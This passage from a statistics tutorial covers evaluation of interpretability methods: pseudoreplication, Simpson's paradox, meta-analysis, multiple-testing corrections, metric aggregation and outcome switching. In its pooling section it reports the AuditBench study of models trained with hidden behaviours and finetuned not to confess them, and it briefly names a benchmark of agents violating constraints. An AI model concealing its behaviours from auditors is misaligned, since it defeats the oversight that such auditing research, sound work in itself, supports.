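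Correcting for related scores sometimes changes a conclusion. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) measures how much accuracy AI agents lose when their first call to a tool returns a faulty result, with two runs per question. For Gemma-4-31B the loss was 5.2 points. Treating the two runs as independent gave an interval from 0.9 to 11.3, while resampling whole questions gave −0.1 to 11.0, which includes zero. The two intervals come from different formulas, so the correction may not explain the whole change. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, resampling 146 families of related tasks instead of 210 individual tasks widened each side of the score's interval by at most 1.6 points. The families averaged only 1.4 tasks each, so there was little duplication to correct.

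### Resampling pairs or resampling models

Pseudoreplication is harder to spot when each result involves two models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool built on one model works on another. One tool was a direction in activation space that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They learned a linear map between two models' activations, used it to move the direction from the first model to the second, and compared its benefit with that of the second model's own direction. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs.

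With a map trained on ordinary questions, the carried direction recovered an average of 16% of the benefit on ARC, a set of school science questions. Resampling pairs gives a 95% interval from 2% to 30%, which suggests that the transfer works to some extent. But resampling models gives an interval from −23% to 46%, so the transfer may not work at all.

The intervals differ because each model appears in many pairs. If one model is a poor source of directions, it lowers the result for every pair in which it is the source. Let the result for source $i$ and target $j$ be $\mu+s_i+t_j+e_{ij}$, where $s_i$ and $t_j$ are independent effects of the two models. With $k$ models, the average over all ordered pairs has variance

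$$\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_t^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k(k-1)}.$$

Resampling pairs in effect divides all three variances by $k(k-1)$. For eleven models, the resulting standard error can be too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$. Armstrong and colleagues found that resampling models gave intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs, and they used the wider intervals throughout. Their bootstrap draws eleven models with replacement and weights each pair by the product of the number of times its source and target were drawn. A pair whose source is drawn twice and target three times counts six times, and a pair missing either model drops out.

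Repeating the whole procedure with five seeds on the same models gave averages from 4% to 22%. That spread shows the uncertainty about these particular models, while the wide interval applies to models in general.

A large number of comparisons can also come from very few measurements. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated one untrained language model eleven times and compared every evaluation with every other to see how often apparent improvements arise by chance. These eleven evaluations gave 110 ordered comparisons.

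### Gaps that reverse under pooling

Pooling can also make the worse method look better, however many independent scores there are. In this invented example, higher scores are better and each recipe has forty SAEs.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 of 50 | 0.70 (10 SAEs) | 0.72 (30 SAEs) |
| L0 of 200 | 0.90 (30 SAEs) | 0.92 (10 SAEs) |
| Average over all SAEs | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Recipe B scores 0.02 higher than recipe A at both sparsity levels but 0.08 lower when the levels are pooled, because denser SAEs score higher on this metric and most of A's SAEs are dense. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Collecting more SAEs in the same proportions would make the misleading pooled result look more certain without correcting it.

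Medical statisticians know the problem from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. In *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat* (2002), Douglas Altman and Jonathan Deeks showed that adding up all the patients as if they came from one large trial gives biased results when some trials assign unequal numbers to the two treatments. The totals then mix the effect of treatment with differences between trials. The solution is to compare treatments within each trial first and then combine those comparisons.

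Missing results can have a similar effect. In *AxBench*, prompting has an average steering score of 0.894 and full finetuning 0.676, a gap of 0.22. But the prompting average covers two layers in each of two models, while the finetuning average covers only the smaller model. On that model's two layers, prompting averages 0.71 and finetuning 0.68, so the gap is only 0.04. This comparison still isn't fully matched, because finetuning ran on just 20 of the 500 concepts.

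### A reversal in 15,840 circuit analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model if they made different but defensible choices. Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, varying the discovery objective, the patching rule, the altered inputs, the metric, the threshold for keeping connections, the prompt and the seed.

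The preregistered grid had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the threshold. The losses were uneven across the four metrics, so one metric accounted for 52% of the analyses that produced a claim instead of the planned 25%.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give claim $c$, it is

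$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The flip rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The most common claim was a large circuit in early layers (41% of the analyses), followed by a small circuit in late layers (28%). Using the same metric in every analysis made more difference than any other single choice, but it lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%.

To find out whether the discovered circuits were more stable than chance, Mahale generated random circuits of the same sizes. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 0.7316 against 0.6774. Among pairs of equal size, they looked more stable, at 0.2746 against 0.4230. The rates at each size explain the reversal:

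| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.464 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.512 | 0.637 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.571 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs of equal size | | 0.275 | 0.423 |
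| All pairs | | 0.732 | 0.677 |

Only 21% of pairs contain two circuits of the same size. The other 79% mostly measure how claims change with size, and the published totals imply that they flip at a rate of about 0.85 for discovered circuits and 0.74 for random ones. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so it always gives the same claim. No pair among the 3,384 analyses of such circuits can flip, which makes random circuits look stable for a trivial reason. Discovered circuits all give the same claim only at 5,000 or more connections.

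The reversal comes from the pairs in which the circuits differ in size. It isn't the textbook form of Simpson's paradox, because both groups have the same mix of sizes.

The equal-size figures are also averages, and circuits with ten connections contribute more than half of the pairs. If each of the ten sizes counted equally, the averages would be 0.386 for discovered circuits and 0.356 for random ones, and the order would reverse again. No single average can show how the comparison changes with circuit size. The discovered circuits were more stable than random ones up to 200 connections, less stable from 500 to 2,000, and equally stable above that.

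The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it, so nobody knows whether the flip rate or the reversal would be similar on other models or tasks. The narrow intervals don't reflect this uncertainty, because they come from resampling analyses within the grid.

### Matching and pairing

Comparing methods at the same sparsity or size is the most direct way to avoid such reversals. For SAEs, a researcher can proceed as follows:

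1. Choose several L0 values in the range that users care about.
2. Train every recipe at each value, with several training seeds.
3. If an SAE misses its intended L0, estimate the score at the intended value by interpolating between neighbouring SAEs of the same recipe.
4. Subtract one recipe's score from the other's at each L0.
5. Report the differences separately, then average them with weights chosen in advance.

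Karvonen and colleagues similarly recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. In their results, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics at typical L0 values, from 40 to 200, but were often no better than other designs above 200. An average that included many SAEs with L0 above 200 would therefore understate the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at typical values.

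Matching circuits by size also involves choosing how much weight each size gets. Mueller and colleagues compare circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections, and combine the scores into an area over the whole range. The circuit with half the connections gets a weight of 0.40, while the five smallest, with at most 2% of the connections, get 0.03 in total. The scores for small circuits are therefore more useful than the area to someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

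Matching can remove a real advantage. L0 is a setting in some SAE designs, but a circuit's size often results from the method itself. If method A reproduces the model's behaviour with 50 connections and method B needs 500, comparing them at equal size hides part of A's advantage. A fairer comparison would match the methods on faithfulness and compare their sizes, or report the full curve of faithfulness against size.

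When methods are compared on matched configurations, the analysis should use paired differences. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, compares two models only on the same task with the same judge, so differences in task difficulty and judge strictness cancel. With 178 tasks and three judges, each pair of models has 534 comparisons. To compute intervals for each model's average score, the paper resamples tasks, because three judges' scores for the same task are not independent.

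The *AxBench* detection scores cover too few configurations to establish whether the paper's own method, ReFT-r1, is better than difference-in-means. ReFT-r1 scores higher in three of the four layers tested, by 0.004, 0.019 and 0.011, but lower by 0.052 in the fourth. The mean difference is −0.0045, slightly favoring difference-in-means, with a 95% t-interval from −0.056 to 0.047. Even this interval treats two layers of the same model as independent. When the scores are averaged within each model, ReFT-r1 does better on Gemma-2-2B and worse on Gemma-2-9B.

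### Combining results from several models

The simplest way to avoid pseudoreplication is to average the paired differences within each model and then analyse one number per model. In the invented example below, a researcher measured B's advantage over A on five models, with a standard error of 0.01 for each.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's advantage | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.024 |

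Random-effects meta-analysis combines results like these while allowing the true advantage to differ between models. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate how much the true advantage varies. The five values have a variance of 0.00093. Measurement noise accounts for $0.01^2=0.0001$, which leaves $\tau^2=0.00083$, or a standard deviation of about 0.029 between models.
2. Weight each model by $1/(s_i^2+\tau^2)$, where $s_i$ is its standard error. The weights are equal here because the standard errors are.
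3. Calculate the standard error of the average, $\sqrt{0.00093/5}=0.0136$. With the t-multiplier for five values, 2.776, the 95% interval for the average advantage runs from −0.014 to 0.062.
4. Calculate a prediction interval for the true advantage on a new model, $\hat\mu\pm t\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$. It runs from −0.064 to 0.112.

A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that the true advantage is the same on every model, would give an interval from 0.015 to 0.033 and lead to a confident conclusion that B is better. The prediction interval is the most useful of the three for an auditor with a new model, and it shows that B could easily do worse on that model. This interval assumes that the new model resembles the five tested ones and that true advantages follow a roughly normal distribution, which five values are too few to check.

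Cochran's Q tests whether the results differ by more than measurement noise would explain. It adds up the squared deviations from the average, each divided by its squared standard error. Here Q is 37.2, whereas noise alone would give about 4. Checking whether intervals overlap is much less sensitive. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting failures of AI agents, measured in four settings how quickly a bootstrap's uncertainty falls as data accumulate. Under a rule fixed in advance, the four results would count as agreeing only if all their intervals overlapped and Q was not significant. All the intervals overlapped, but Q was 14.90 with three degrees of freedom ($p=0.0019$), so the results did not count as agreeing.

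A mixed-effects model does the same job when the individual scores are available. Let $d_{ij}$ be B's advantage in configuration $j$ of model $i$:

$$d_{ij}=\mu+u_i+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average advantage, $u_i$ is model $i$'s deviation from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. With $k$ models and $m$ configurations each, the estimate of $\mu$ has variance $\tau^2/k+\sigma_e^2/(km)$, so adding configurations per model shrinks only the second term. The equation can also include training seeds or datasets as sources of variation.

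A common mistake is to fit a regression to raw scores with a separate baseline for each model but a single method effect. This regression allows some models to be easier than others but assumes that B's advantage is the same on all of them. It also needs a separate method effect for each model. With only three or four models, the software may estimate $\tau^2$ as zero because there is too little data, which makes the interval far too narrow.

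Mahale used a mixed-effects model to find out what determines circuit size. The combination of patching rule and altered inputs accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log size, and the metric accounted for 0.7%. But the metric affected the claims more than any other choice did, so a variance decomposition applies only to the outcome it was calculated for.

The bootstrap also works if it preserves the structure of the data. A stratified bootstrap resamples separately within each sparsity level or task, so every resampled dataset keeps the original mix. This suits groups that would be the same if someone repeated the study, such as a fixed set of L0 values. When the groups are a sample from a larger population, such as language models, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, has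 two versions of each of 40 scenarios. Its bootstrap resamples scenarios, keeps both versions together, and recalculates both AI models' scores on the same draw when comparing them.

Rank tests are an alternative when a few extreme results dominate the average. Janez Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two methods and the Friedman test for more than two. Both tests use one score per method for each dataset. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between the two methods' scores by absolute size, then compares the sum of the ranks for one method's wins with the sum for the other's.

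In the circuit scores of Mueller and colleagues, the overall winner has an average distance from the full model of 0.068 across eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.095 for a close variant that averages gradients between activations instead of inputs. But the variant is better on four combinations, worse on three and tied on four. Most of the winner's lead comes from two sets of science questions on Llama-3.1. Ranking the seven untied differences by size reduces the influence of those two results. The ranks total 15.5 for the winner and 12.5 for the variant, which is no evidence that either is generally better.

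Ranks ignore the size of the large differences, which may be what a user cares about most. Using ranks also doesn't fix pseudoreplication, since five of the eleven combinations use the same Llama model. With only five independent models, the Wilcoxon test can't reach $p<0.05$ even if one method wins on all of them, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

### When pooling is legitimate

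A pooled average makes sense if it describes a mix of situations that someone will face. An auditor who will use one tool on many kinds of model may want its average success rate, even if the tool works better on some kinds than others. The methods must then be run on the same configurations, the average must be weighted to match the intended use, and the uncertainty must be estimated from variation across the units to which the claim generalises. The separate results should still be available, because another user may face a different mix.

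*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows that an average over settings can hide opposite effects. In the study, an AI investigator was given various tools for finding hidden behaviours in 56 models, which combine 14 behaviours with four training set-ups. On models trained on synthetic documents and then finetuned not to confess, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations and then finetuned in the same way, they changed it by less than 1 point. When the models were trained not to confess with a stronger method called KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on those trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations. Averaged over the four set-ups, the effect is less than half a point, which suggests that the tools make no difference, although they help in one set-up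 and hurt in two.

Each tool's overall success rate in *AuditBench* comes from 896 runs, 16 per model. If runs on the same model had an ICC of 0.5, the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 105 independent ones. For a claim about new behaviours, they would be equivalent to even fewer, because only 14 behaviours were tested. All 56 models in the main experiment derive from Llama 3.3 70B, so the runs can't show how the effect varies between base models.

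The five comparison papers pool their results in different ways. *SAEBench* mostly plots scores against sparsity. One figure averages all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is meant for studying the effect of dictionary size, not for comparing designs, because the designs' L0 values are distributed differently. They also report results for their two language models separately, which matters because the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on spurious correlation removal appears on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. The Matryoshka paper's main absorption result compares SAEs at a single shared L0 of 40.

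*MIB* lists circuit scores separately for each model and task, then names the best method on average. Its other track reports both the average over all layers and the best layer. The average favours methods that work throughout the network, while the best layer matters more to a researcher who can search for it. *AxBench* weights its four layers equally, which is reasonable for methods that ran on all four.

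*Pando* averages results over hundreds of finetuned models, separately for each way the models were trained to explain themselves. The individual models are the right units for a claim about new hidden rules in Gemma-2-2B. But they were all finetuned from that one base model, so they count as a single observation for a claim about other language models.

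## Comparing methods on several metrics

Even after proper averaging over models, a comparison still has one result per metric, and interpretability methods usually have many metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses 34 scores for each SAE. Suppose two recipes are equally good and a researcher runs 34 independent tests at the 5% level. The chance that at least one test declares a winner is

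$$1-0.95^{34}\approx0.83.$$

If two recipes perform equally well and are compared in 34 tests at the two-sided 5% level, an average of 1.7 tests will falsely show a winner. About half of these false wins will go to the older recipe, and a researcher promoting the new one is less likely to publicise those. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win for the new recipe is $1-0.975^{34}$, or about 58%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) also uses the chance of at least one false win, and gives a figure of 22% for ten independent outcomes.

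Comparing more methods also adds tests. Seven SAE designs form 21 pairs, so eight metrics give 168 comparisons.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose recipe B scores higher than recipe A on eight metrics, with the invented p-values below. Each correction sets a limit that a p-value must not exceed.

| Order | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
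| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With eight tests, the chance of any false win is then at most the sum of the separate chances, $8\times0.05/8=0.05$.

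The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of metrics not yet tested, so the limits are 0.05/8, 0.05/7, 0.05/6 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, which here is the third.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from the largest p-value and works down until it reaches one that is at most $0.05k/8$, where $k$ is its position counting from the smallest. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Here $k$ is 5. The fourth p-value, 0.026, is above its own limit but still counts because the fifth is below its limit.

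As *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) notes, Benjamini–Hochberg controls the expected share of false wins among the declared wins, not the chance of any false win. It therefore suits long tables where readers can tolerate a few errors. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends it as the default for reporting which of many tests are significant. If a single win would justify the claim that B beats A, Holm is the better choice.

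The number of metrics also affects how many training runs a study needs. By the earlier formula, 80% power for a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per recipe. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 26 runs for eight metrics and 32 runs for 34 metrics. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which studies experiments on online products, finds that Benjamini–Hochberg has almost no advantage in power over Bonferroni when few metrics have really changed. It concludes that researchers should worry less about using Bonferroni and should aim for a small, well-defined set of deciding metrics whichever correction they choose.

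No correction can rescue p-values that pseudoreplication has made too small.

### What correlation between metrics changes

The 34 SAE scores are not independent. Fourteen of them are SCR and TPP, each at seven settings, so a lucky training run may raise several scores together and produce several false wins at once. If every pair of the 34 test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false win would fall from 83% to about 53%. With perfect correlation it would be 5%, because all 34 tests would give the same result.

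When metrics are correlated, Bonferroni and Holm remain valid but become stricter than necessary. Resampling can recover some of the lost power. A researcher shuffles the recipe labels among the training runs, recalculates the test statistic for every metric, and records the largest value. After many shuffles, the cutoff for the top 5% of these maxima gives a threshold that accounts for the correlation. The FDA warns that such methods usually need large samples. With three runs per recipe, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10.

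Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, and *HistGramBench* (2026) adds it as a check when comparing six AI models. For eight tests, Benjamini–Yekutieli divides each limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac18=2.72$, which leaves only one of the five wins.

### When metrics rank the same SAEs differently

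Corrections guard against wins that arise by chance, so they can't settle a comparison in which method A really is better on one metric and method B on another.

Chanin measured how often this happens using Spearman's rank correlation. For four SAEs it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an SAE's ranks on two metrics. Identical rankings give 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1.

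The first set of SAEs contained BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with either 50 or 100 active features. The average correlation across all pairs of 30 metrics was 0.44. The second set contained the four similar Matryoshka versions from the retraining experiment, and the average across all pairs of 17 metrics was 0.08. Seventeen unrelated random rankings would reach that average roughly 8% of the time, so there is little evidence that the metrics agree at all on the similar SAEs. The 0.44 average may overstate the agreement between different kinds of test, since the 30 metrics include several settings of the same test.

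One possible explanation is noise. If two metrics measure the same quality but each has independent errors, the expected correlation between them is approximately

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each metric's correlation with itself when someone scores the same SAEs again. If both are 0.5, two metrics that agree perfectly apart from noise will show a correlation of only about 0.5. Training luck is a less obvious explanation, because all the metrics scored the same trained SAEs. A run that improved the quality both metrics measure should have raised both scores. It can still cause disagreement if it affects only the particular concepts that one metric tests.

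Sparse probing with one feature and sparse probing with ten differ only in the number of features, so one of these kinds of noise probably explains the correlation of −0.4 between them.

The metrics may also measure different qualities. In the second set, the same Matryoshka version did best on all four basic scores, such as reconstruction error, on every training seed. On the sae-probes test with five features, a single other version did best on every seed. On any one metric, the same version would come first on all three seeds by luck one time in sixteen, so this isn't conclusive, but a real trade-off would produce this kind of repeated disagreement. More training seeds would settle whether the trade-off is real.

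The remaining possibility is that one of the metrics doesn't track the quality of an explanation at all, which rankings alone can't reveal.

### How the rule for combining metrics picks the winner

The scores below are invented, and higher is better on every metric. Assume that noise is negligible, so all the gaps are real.

| Method | Sparse probing | RAVEL | Autointerpretability | Variance explained | Mean | Average rank |
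|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.745 | 2.75 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.780 | 2.25 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.770 | 1.50 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.735 | 3.50 |

A wins if sparse probing decides the comparison, B has the best mean, and C has the best average rank.

**A primary metric** decides the main claim. If researchers name it in advance, they need no correction for the other metrics. The intended use should determine which metric is primary, since A, B and C each win on at least one. *Pando* comes closest to this approach because its main comparison uses only the auditing agents' accuracy on new cases.

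Metrics are **co-primary** if a method must win on all of them to succeed. FDA gives the example of a migraine drug that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Each test can use the full 5% level because a single false win is not enough for success. Requiring every win reduces power. If a method has an 80% chance of success on each metric and the metrics are independent, its chance of success on all of them is 64% with two metrics and 41% with four. FDA rejects relaxing the 5% level to compensate. In the table, no method wins on all four metrics, but C succeeds if only RAVEL and autointerpretability are co-primary.

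A less demanding rule requires superiority on one metric and non-inferiority on the rest. This would suit Bussmann and colleagues' judgment that slightly worse reconstruction is acceptable in return for far less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs explained two percentage points less variance than BatchTopK SAEs, so they would fail with a non-inferiority margin of one point but might pass with a margin of three, depending on the confidence interval.

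In **an ordered sequence**, you test the metrics in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. If the order is sparse probing and then RAVEL, A passes the first test and fails the second, so the claim covers only sparse probing. A poorly chosen order can exclude a strong result. In FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the second doesn't count as significant even though its p-value is 0.001.

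**A composite score** combines several metrics into one number. B has the best mean in the table largely because variance explained varies by 0.15 across methods, while autointerpretability varies by only 0.04. Rescaling each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1 puts C first, with 0.70 to B's 0.53. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects more generally that a plain average treats unlike metrics as if they were alike.

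A composite can also hide which part improved. The FDA describes a kidney trial whose main outcome was the first occurrence of any of three events. Of these first events, 52% were a doubling of creatinine in the blood and 29% were deaths. A drug that prevented only the creatinine doublings could improve the composite without saving any lives, so researchers should report the components too.

The harmonic mean that *AxBench* uses for steering is also a composite. A response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, whereas its ordinary average would be 1.33. This is reasonable because fluent text that ignores the concept should not count as partly successful steering. *AxBench* reports detection separately. Mueller and colleagues also keep their two faithfulness scores separate, and they choose a winner by its average score.

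**Average rank** avoids the problem of scale but, like rank tests, ignores the size of the gaps. B's lead of 0.13 over C on variance explained counts no more than C's lead of 0.02 over B on autointerpretability. Ordering methods by average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each candidate's ranks. *What are the best systems?* (2022) uses the Borda count to approximate the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking that disagrees least with the individual rankings but is often too slow to compute.

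Adding another method can also change how two methods compare on average rank. Suppose A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three metrics and B scores 2, 3 and 1. B wins on two of the three and has the better average rank. Adding a method C that scores 3, 1 and 2 gives all three an average rank of 2. *Better than Average* (2021) describes the same weakness in the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its pairwise wins. The paper's example works only if the third system's last two scores are swapped. The paper connects the problem to Arrow's theorem. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid letting one voter, or here one metric, decide every result.

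**A Pareto comparison** removes a method only if another method is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. C is better than D on all four metrics, so D drops out and A, B and C remain. This requires no weights, but it rarely eliminates many methods when there are many metrics. If two equally good methods are scored on eight independent metrics, one beats the other on all eight less than 1% of the time.

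Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking whether a new SAE design advances the Pareto frontier, and they argue that any single combined score would need arbitrary weights. But their summary, that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight metrics, is also a combined score, with every metric weighted equally. The five metrics are absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They cover only two of the four capabilities the suite is meant to measure, detecting concepts and keeping them separate, so Matryoshka SAEs lead on two of four when counted by capability.

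The choice of tests can therefore matter as much as the rule for combining them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. On another benchmark, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks the paper examined. Leaderboards with many close competitors are easy to reorder, and the reanalysis doesn't separate task differences from seed noise. However, small gaps between similar designs are also common in SAE research.

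### Outcome switching

Naming a primary metric helps only if researchers keep to it. Outcome switching means changing which outcomes a study treats as important after planning it, without disclosing the change. If a researcher tests eight independent metrics and then presents the most favourable one as primary, a new method with no real advantage will falsely appear better 18% of the time instead of 2.5%.

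Medical researchers can measure how common this is because trials have registered plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their protocols or registry entries. Only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones appeared correctly in the published reports. The reports also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes.

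A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of these changes may have been disclosed, and a discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone changed an outcome to get a significant result. However, Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined the effect on significance and found that switching outcomes favoured significant ones in half the trials.

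The switch can be subtle. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 285 trials from gastroenterology and hepatology journals and found a major discrepancy in 76, most often a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. An SAE researcher could similarly keep a metric's name but change the checkpoint, the number of features in a probe or the number of features removed in SCR, so a plan should fix these settings as well as the metric. Few interpretability papers have a public plan, so nobody knows how common such changes are in the field.

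### The case against correction in exploratory work

Strict correction makes real differences harder to find. A researcher looking for promising ideas may reasonably prefer following up a few false leads to missing a good method. The FDA says exploratory outcomes need no adjustment because they generally don't support conclusions.

In exploratory work, an uncorrected win on one of 34 metrics is a good reason to train new SAEs and test that metric again, but it is poor evidence that one method beats another. If the follow-up tests only that metric on the new SAEs, it needs no correction for the other 33.

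A paper can contain both kinds of analysis. *CacheScope* (2026), which compares ways to speed up image and video generators, declared a family of four confirmatory tests and a family of 77 exploratory tests before its authors looked at the results. Each family had a separate Benjamini–Hochberg correction. All four confirmatory results survived, as did 61 of the 62 exploratory results with $p<0.05$. The correction removed so few because 62 is far more than the roughly four results with $p<0.05$ that would be expected among 77 tests if there were no real differences.

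Researchers have to define the families in advance because smaller families have looser limits. In the list of eight p-values, 0.012 is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0063. If the researcher later decides that the metrics form two families of four, the limit becomes 0.0125 and the same result is significant.

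## Reporting gains as percentages

Papers often turn the gap between two scores into a percentage, and the result depends on the denominator. Suppose a new probe raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.96. Accuracy has risen by 1%, error has fallen by 20% (from 0.05 to 0.04), and the odds of a right answer have risen by 26% (from 19 to 24). All three figures correctly describe the same gain of one percentage point. A gain from 0.60 to 0.61 would raise accuracy by 1.7% and cut error by only 2.5%.

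### A 48% difference between two scorings of one SAE

Chanin checked the evaluation code in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by rescoring a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and comparing the results with the SAEBench team's published scores. On TPP with ten features removed, the published score was 0.025 and the average of Chanin's five runs was 0.037, which is 48% higher for the same SAE. The absolute difference of 0.012 is smaller than one standard deviation of the evaluation noise, which was 0.015 for this SAE.

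The published autointerpretability score for the SAE was 0.828, and a rerun on the same SAE gave 0.820, a difference of 1%. The metric's standard deviation was 0.003, so the gap was between two and three standard deviations. Chanin describes all the differences as within noise, and a t-test on this one with five runs gives a p-value of about 0.07. Still, the 1% difference is stronger evidence of a real discrepancy than the 48% difference.

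### How noisy a ratio is

The noise in a percentage gain follows from the coefficients of variation (CVs) of the two scores. If a score $S$ stays fairly close to its mean $\mu$, then $\ln S\approx\ln\mu+(S-\mu)/\mu$, so the variance of $\ln S$ is about $\sigma^2/\mu^2$, the square of the CV. The log of a ratio is the difference between two logs, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\ln\frac{B}{A}\right]\approx \mathrm{CV}_A^2+\mathrm{CV}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{CV}_A\mathrm{CV}_B,$$

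where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores. Statisticians call this kind of approximation the delta method. When the scores have independent noise and equal CVs, the standard deviation of the log ratio is $\sqrt2$ times the CV.

The table applies this to Chanin's reseeding results for the SAE with 65,000 features. The last column uses the same t-multiplier (2.776) as the earlier thresholds and assumes each SAE is scored once.

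| Metric | CV | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Smallest gain that noise would rarely produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.8% |
| Autointerpretability | 0.5% | 0.007 | 2% |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 1.2% | 0.017 | 5% |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.062 | 19% |
| TPP top-50 | 23% | 0.33 | about 150% |

A 10% gain would therefore be far outside the evaluation noise on sae-probes and well within it on SCR. Averaging $n$ scorings of each SAE divides the CVs by $\sqrt n$. As with the absolute thresholds, these figures don't include variation between training runs.

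### Baselines near zero

The approximation fails when the denominator could plausibly be zero. Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s, handles this case. As Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains, it avoids division. Let $\bar x$ be the baseline's average score, $\bar y$ the new method's, and $\rho$ the true ratio. Then $\bar y-\rho\bar x$ has an expected value of zero, and one can test any proposed value of $\rho$ with

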